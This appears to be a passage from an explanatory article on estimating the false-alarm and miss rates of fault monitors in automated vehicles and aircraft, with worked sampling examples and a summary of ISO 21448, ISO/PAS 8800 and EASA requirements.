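Valentin favours one-sided tests for forecasts because a predicted range that is too wide is merely cautious. But a monitor that raises too few alarms may be unsafe, because hidden faults in the calibration set may have pushed its threshold too high, so engineers should run a second test with $p_1$ below the target. A warning from either test is a reason to look for the cause before updating the threshold.

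### Counting misses

Misses are harder to count because they leave no alarm to investigate. To find them, engineers would have to examine the runs without alarms, which are far more numerous and mostly healthy, using evidence from outside the monitor.

Incident reports are one source. They describe real harm but arrive late and omit most misses that ended safely. They can also omit serious misses, as NHTSA suspects in its investigation of Tesla.

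Redundant sensors can reveal misses that caused no accident. Suppose satellite navigation reveals 30 position faults in the taxiing aircraft, and the monitor raised a timely alarm for 24 of them. The estimated miss rate is 6/30, or 20%. This estimate is too low if both methods find large errors but overlook small ones. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, recommend sensors with overlapping views for automated driving, but they consider redundancy poorly suited to hazards the designers never thought of. For those, they favour observing vehicles in the field after release.

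Engineers can also estimate the miss rate by reviewing a sample of the runs without alarms, including some with ordinary scores. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 77 faults and raises no alarm on 10,000 runs. Engineers review the 500 highest-scoring of those runs and find four faults. They then review 500 of the other 9,500 at random and find one. Each randomly chosen run represents 19 runs, so the monitor missed an estimated 4 + 19 = 23 faults. That is 23 of an estimated 100 faults, a miss rate of 23%. The estimate would have been 5% with no faults in the random sample and 35% with two.

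### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles when a function is inadequate for the situation, even though nothing is broken. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or safe. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), manufacturers must reduce the probability that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour "to an acceptable criterion" and use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

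That criterion varies. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how engineers can derive a test distance for automatic emergency braking. They estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the system, require the hazardous event to be rarer than that, and calculate how many kilometres they need to record. If the limit were one event per 10 million kilometres, the rule of three would require 30 million kilometres without an event for 95% confidence. The 2019 version also added a section on field monitoring, as *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* notes. In 2024, ISO published a separate specification on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

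In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", meaning the conditions its designers intend it for. It also asks for "controls for data collection, selection, labelling, quality and representativeness". It suggests that regulators ask, among other questions, whether the validation evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how the operator will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment.

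EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and the reliance placed on the system. A monitor that alone decides when to brake an aircraft would therefore need stronger evidence than one whose alarms a second system checks. The paper sets no minimum number of examples and no limit on false alarms or misses. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and revised technical guidance in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.
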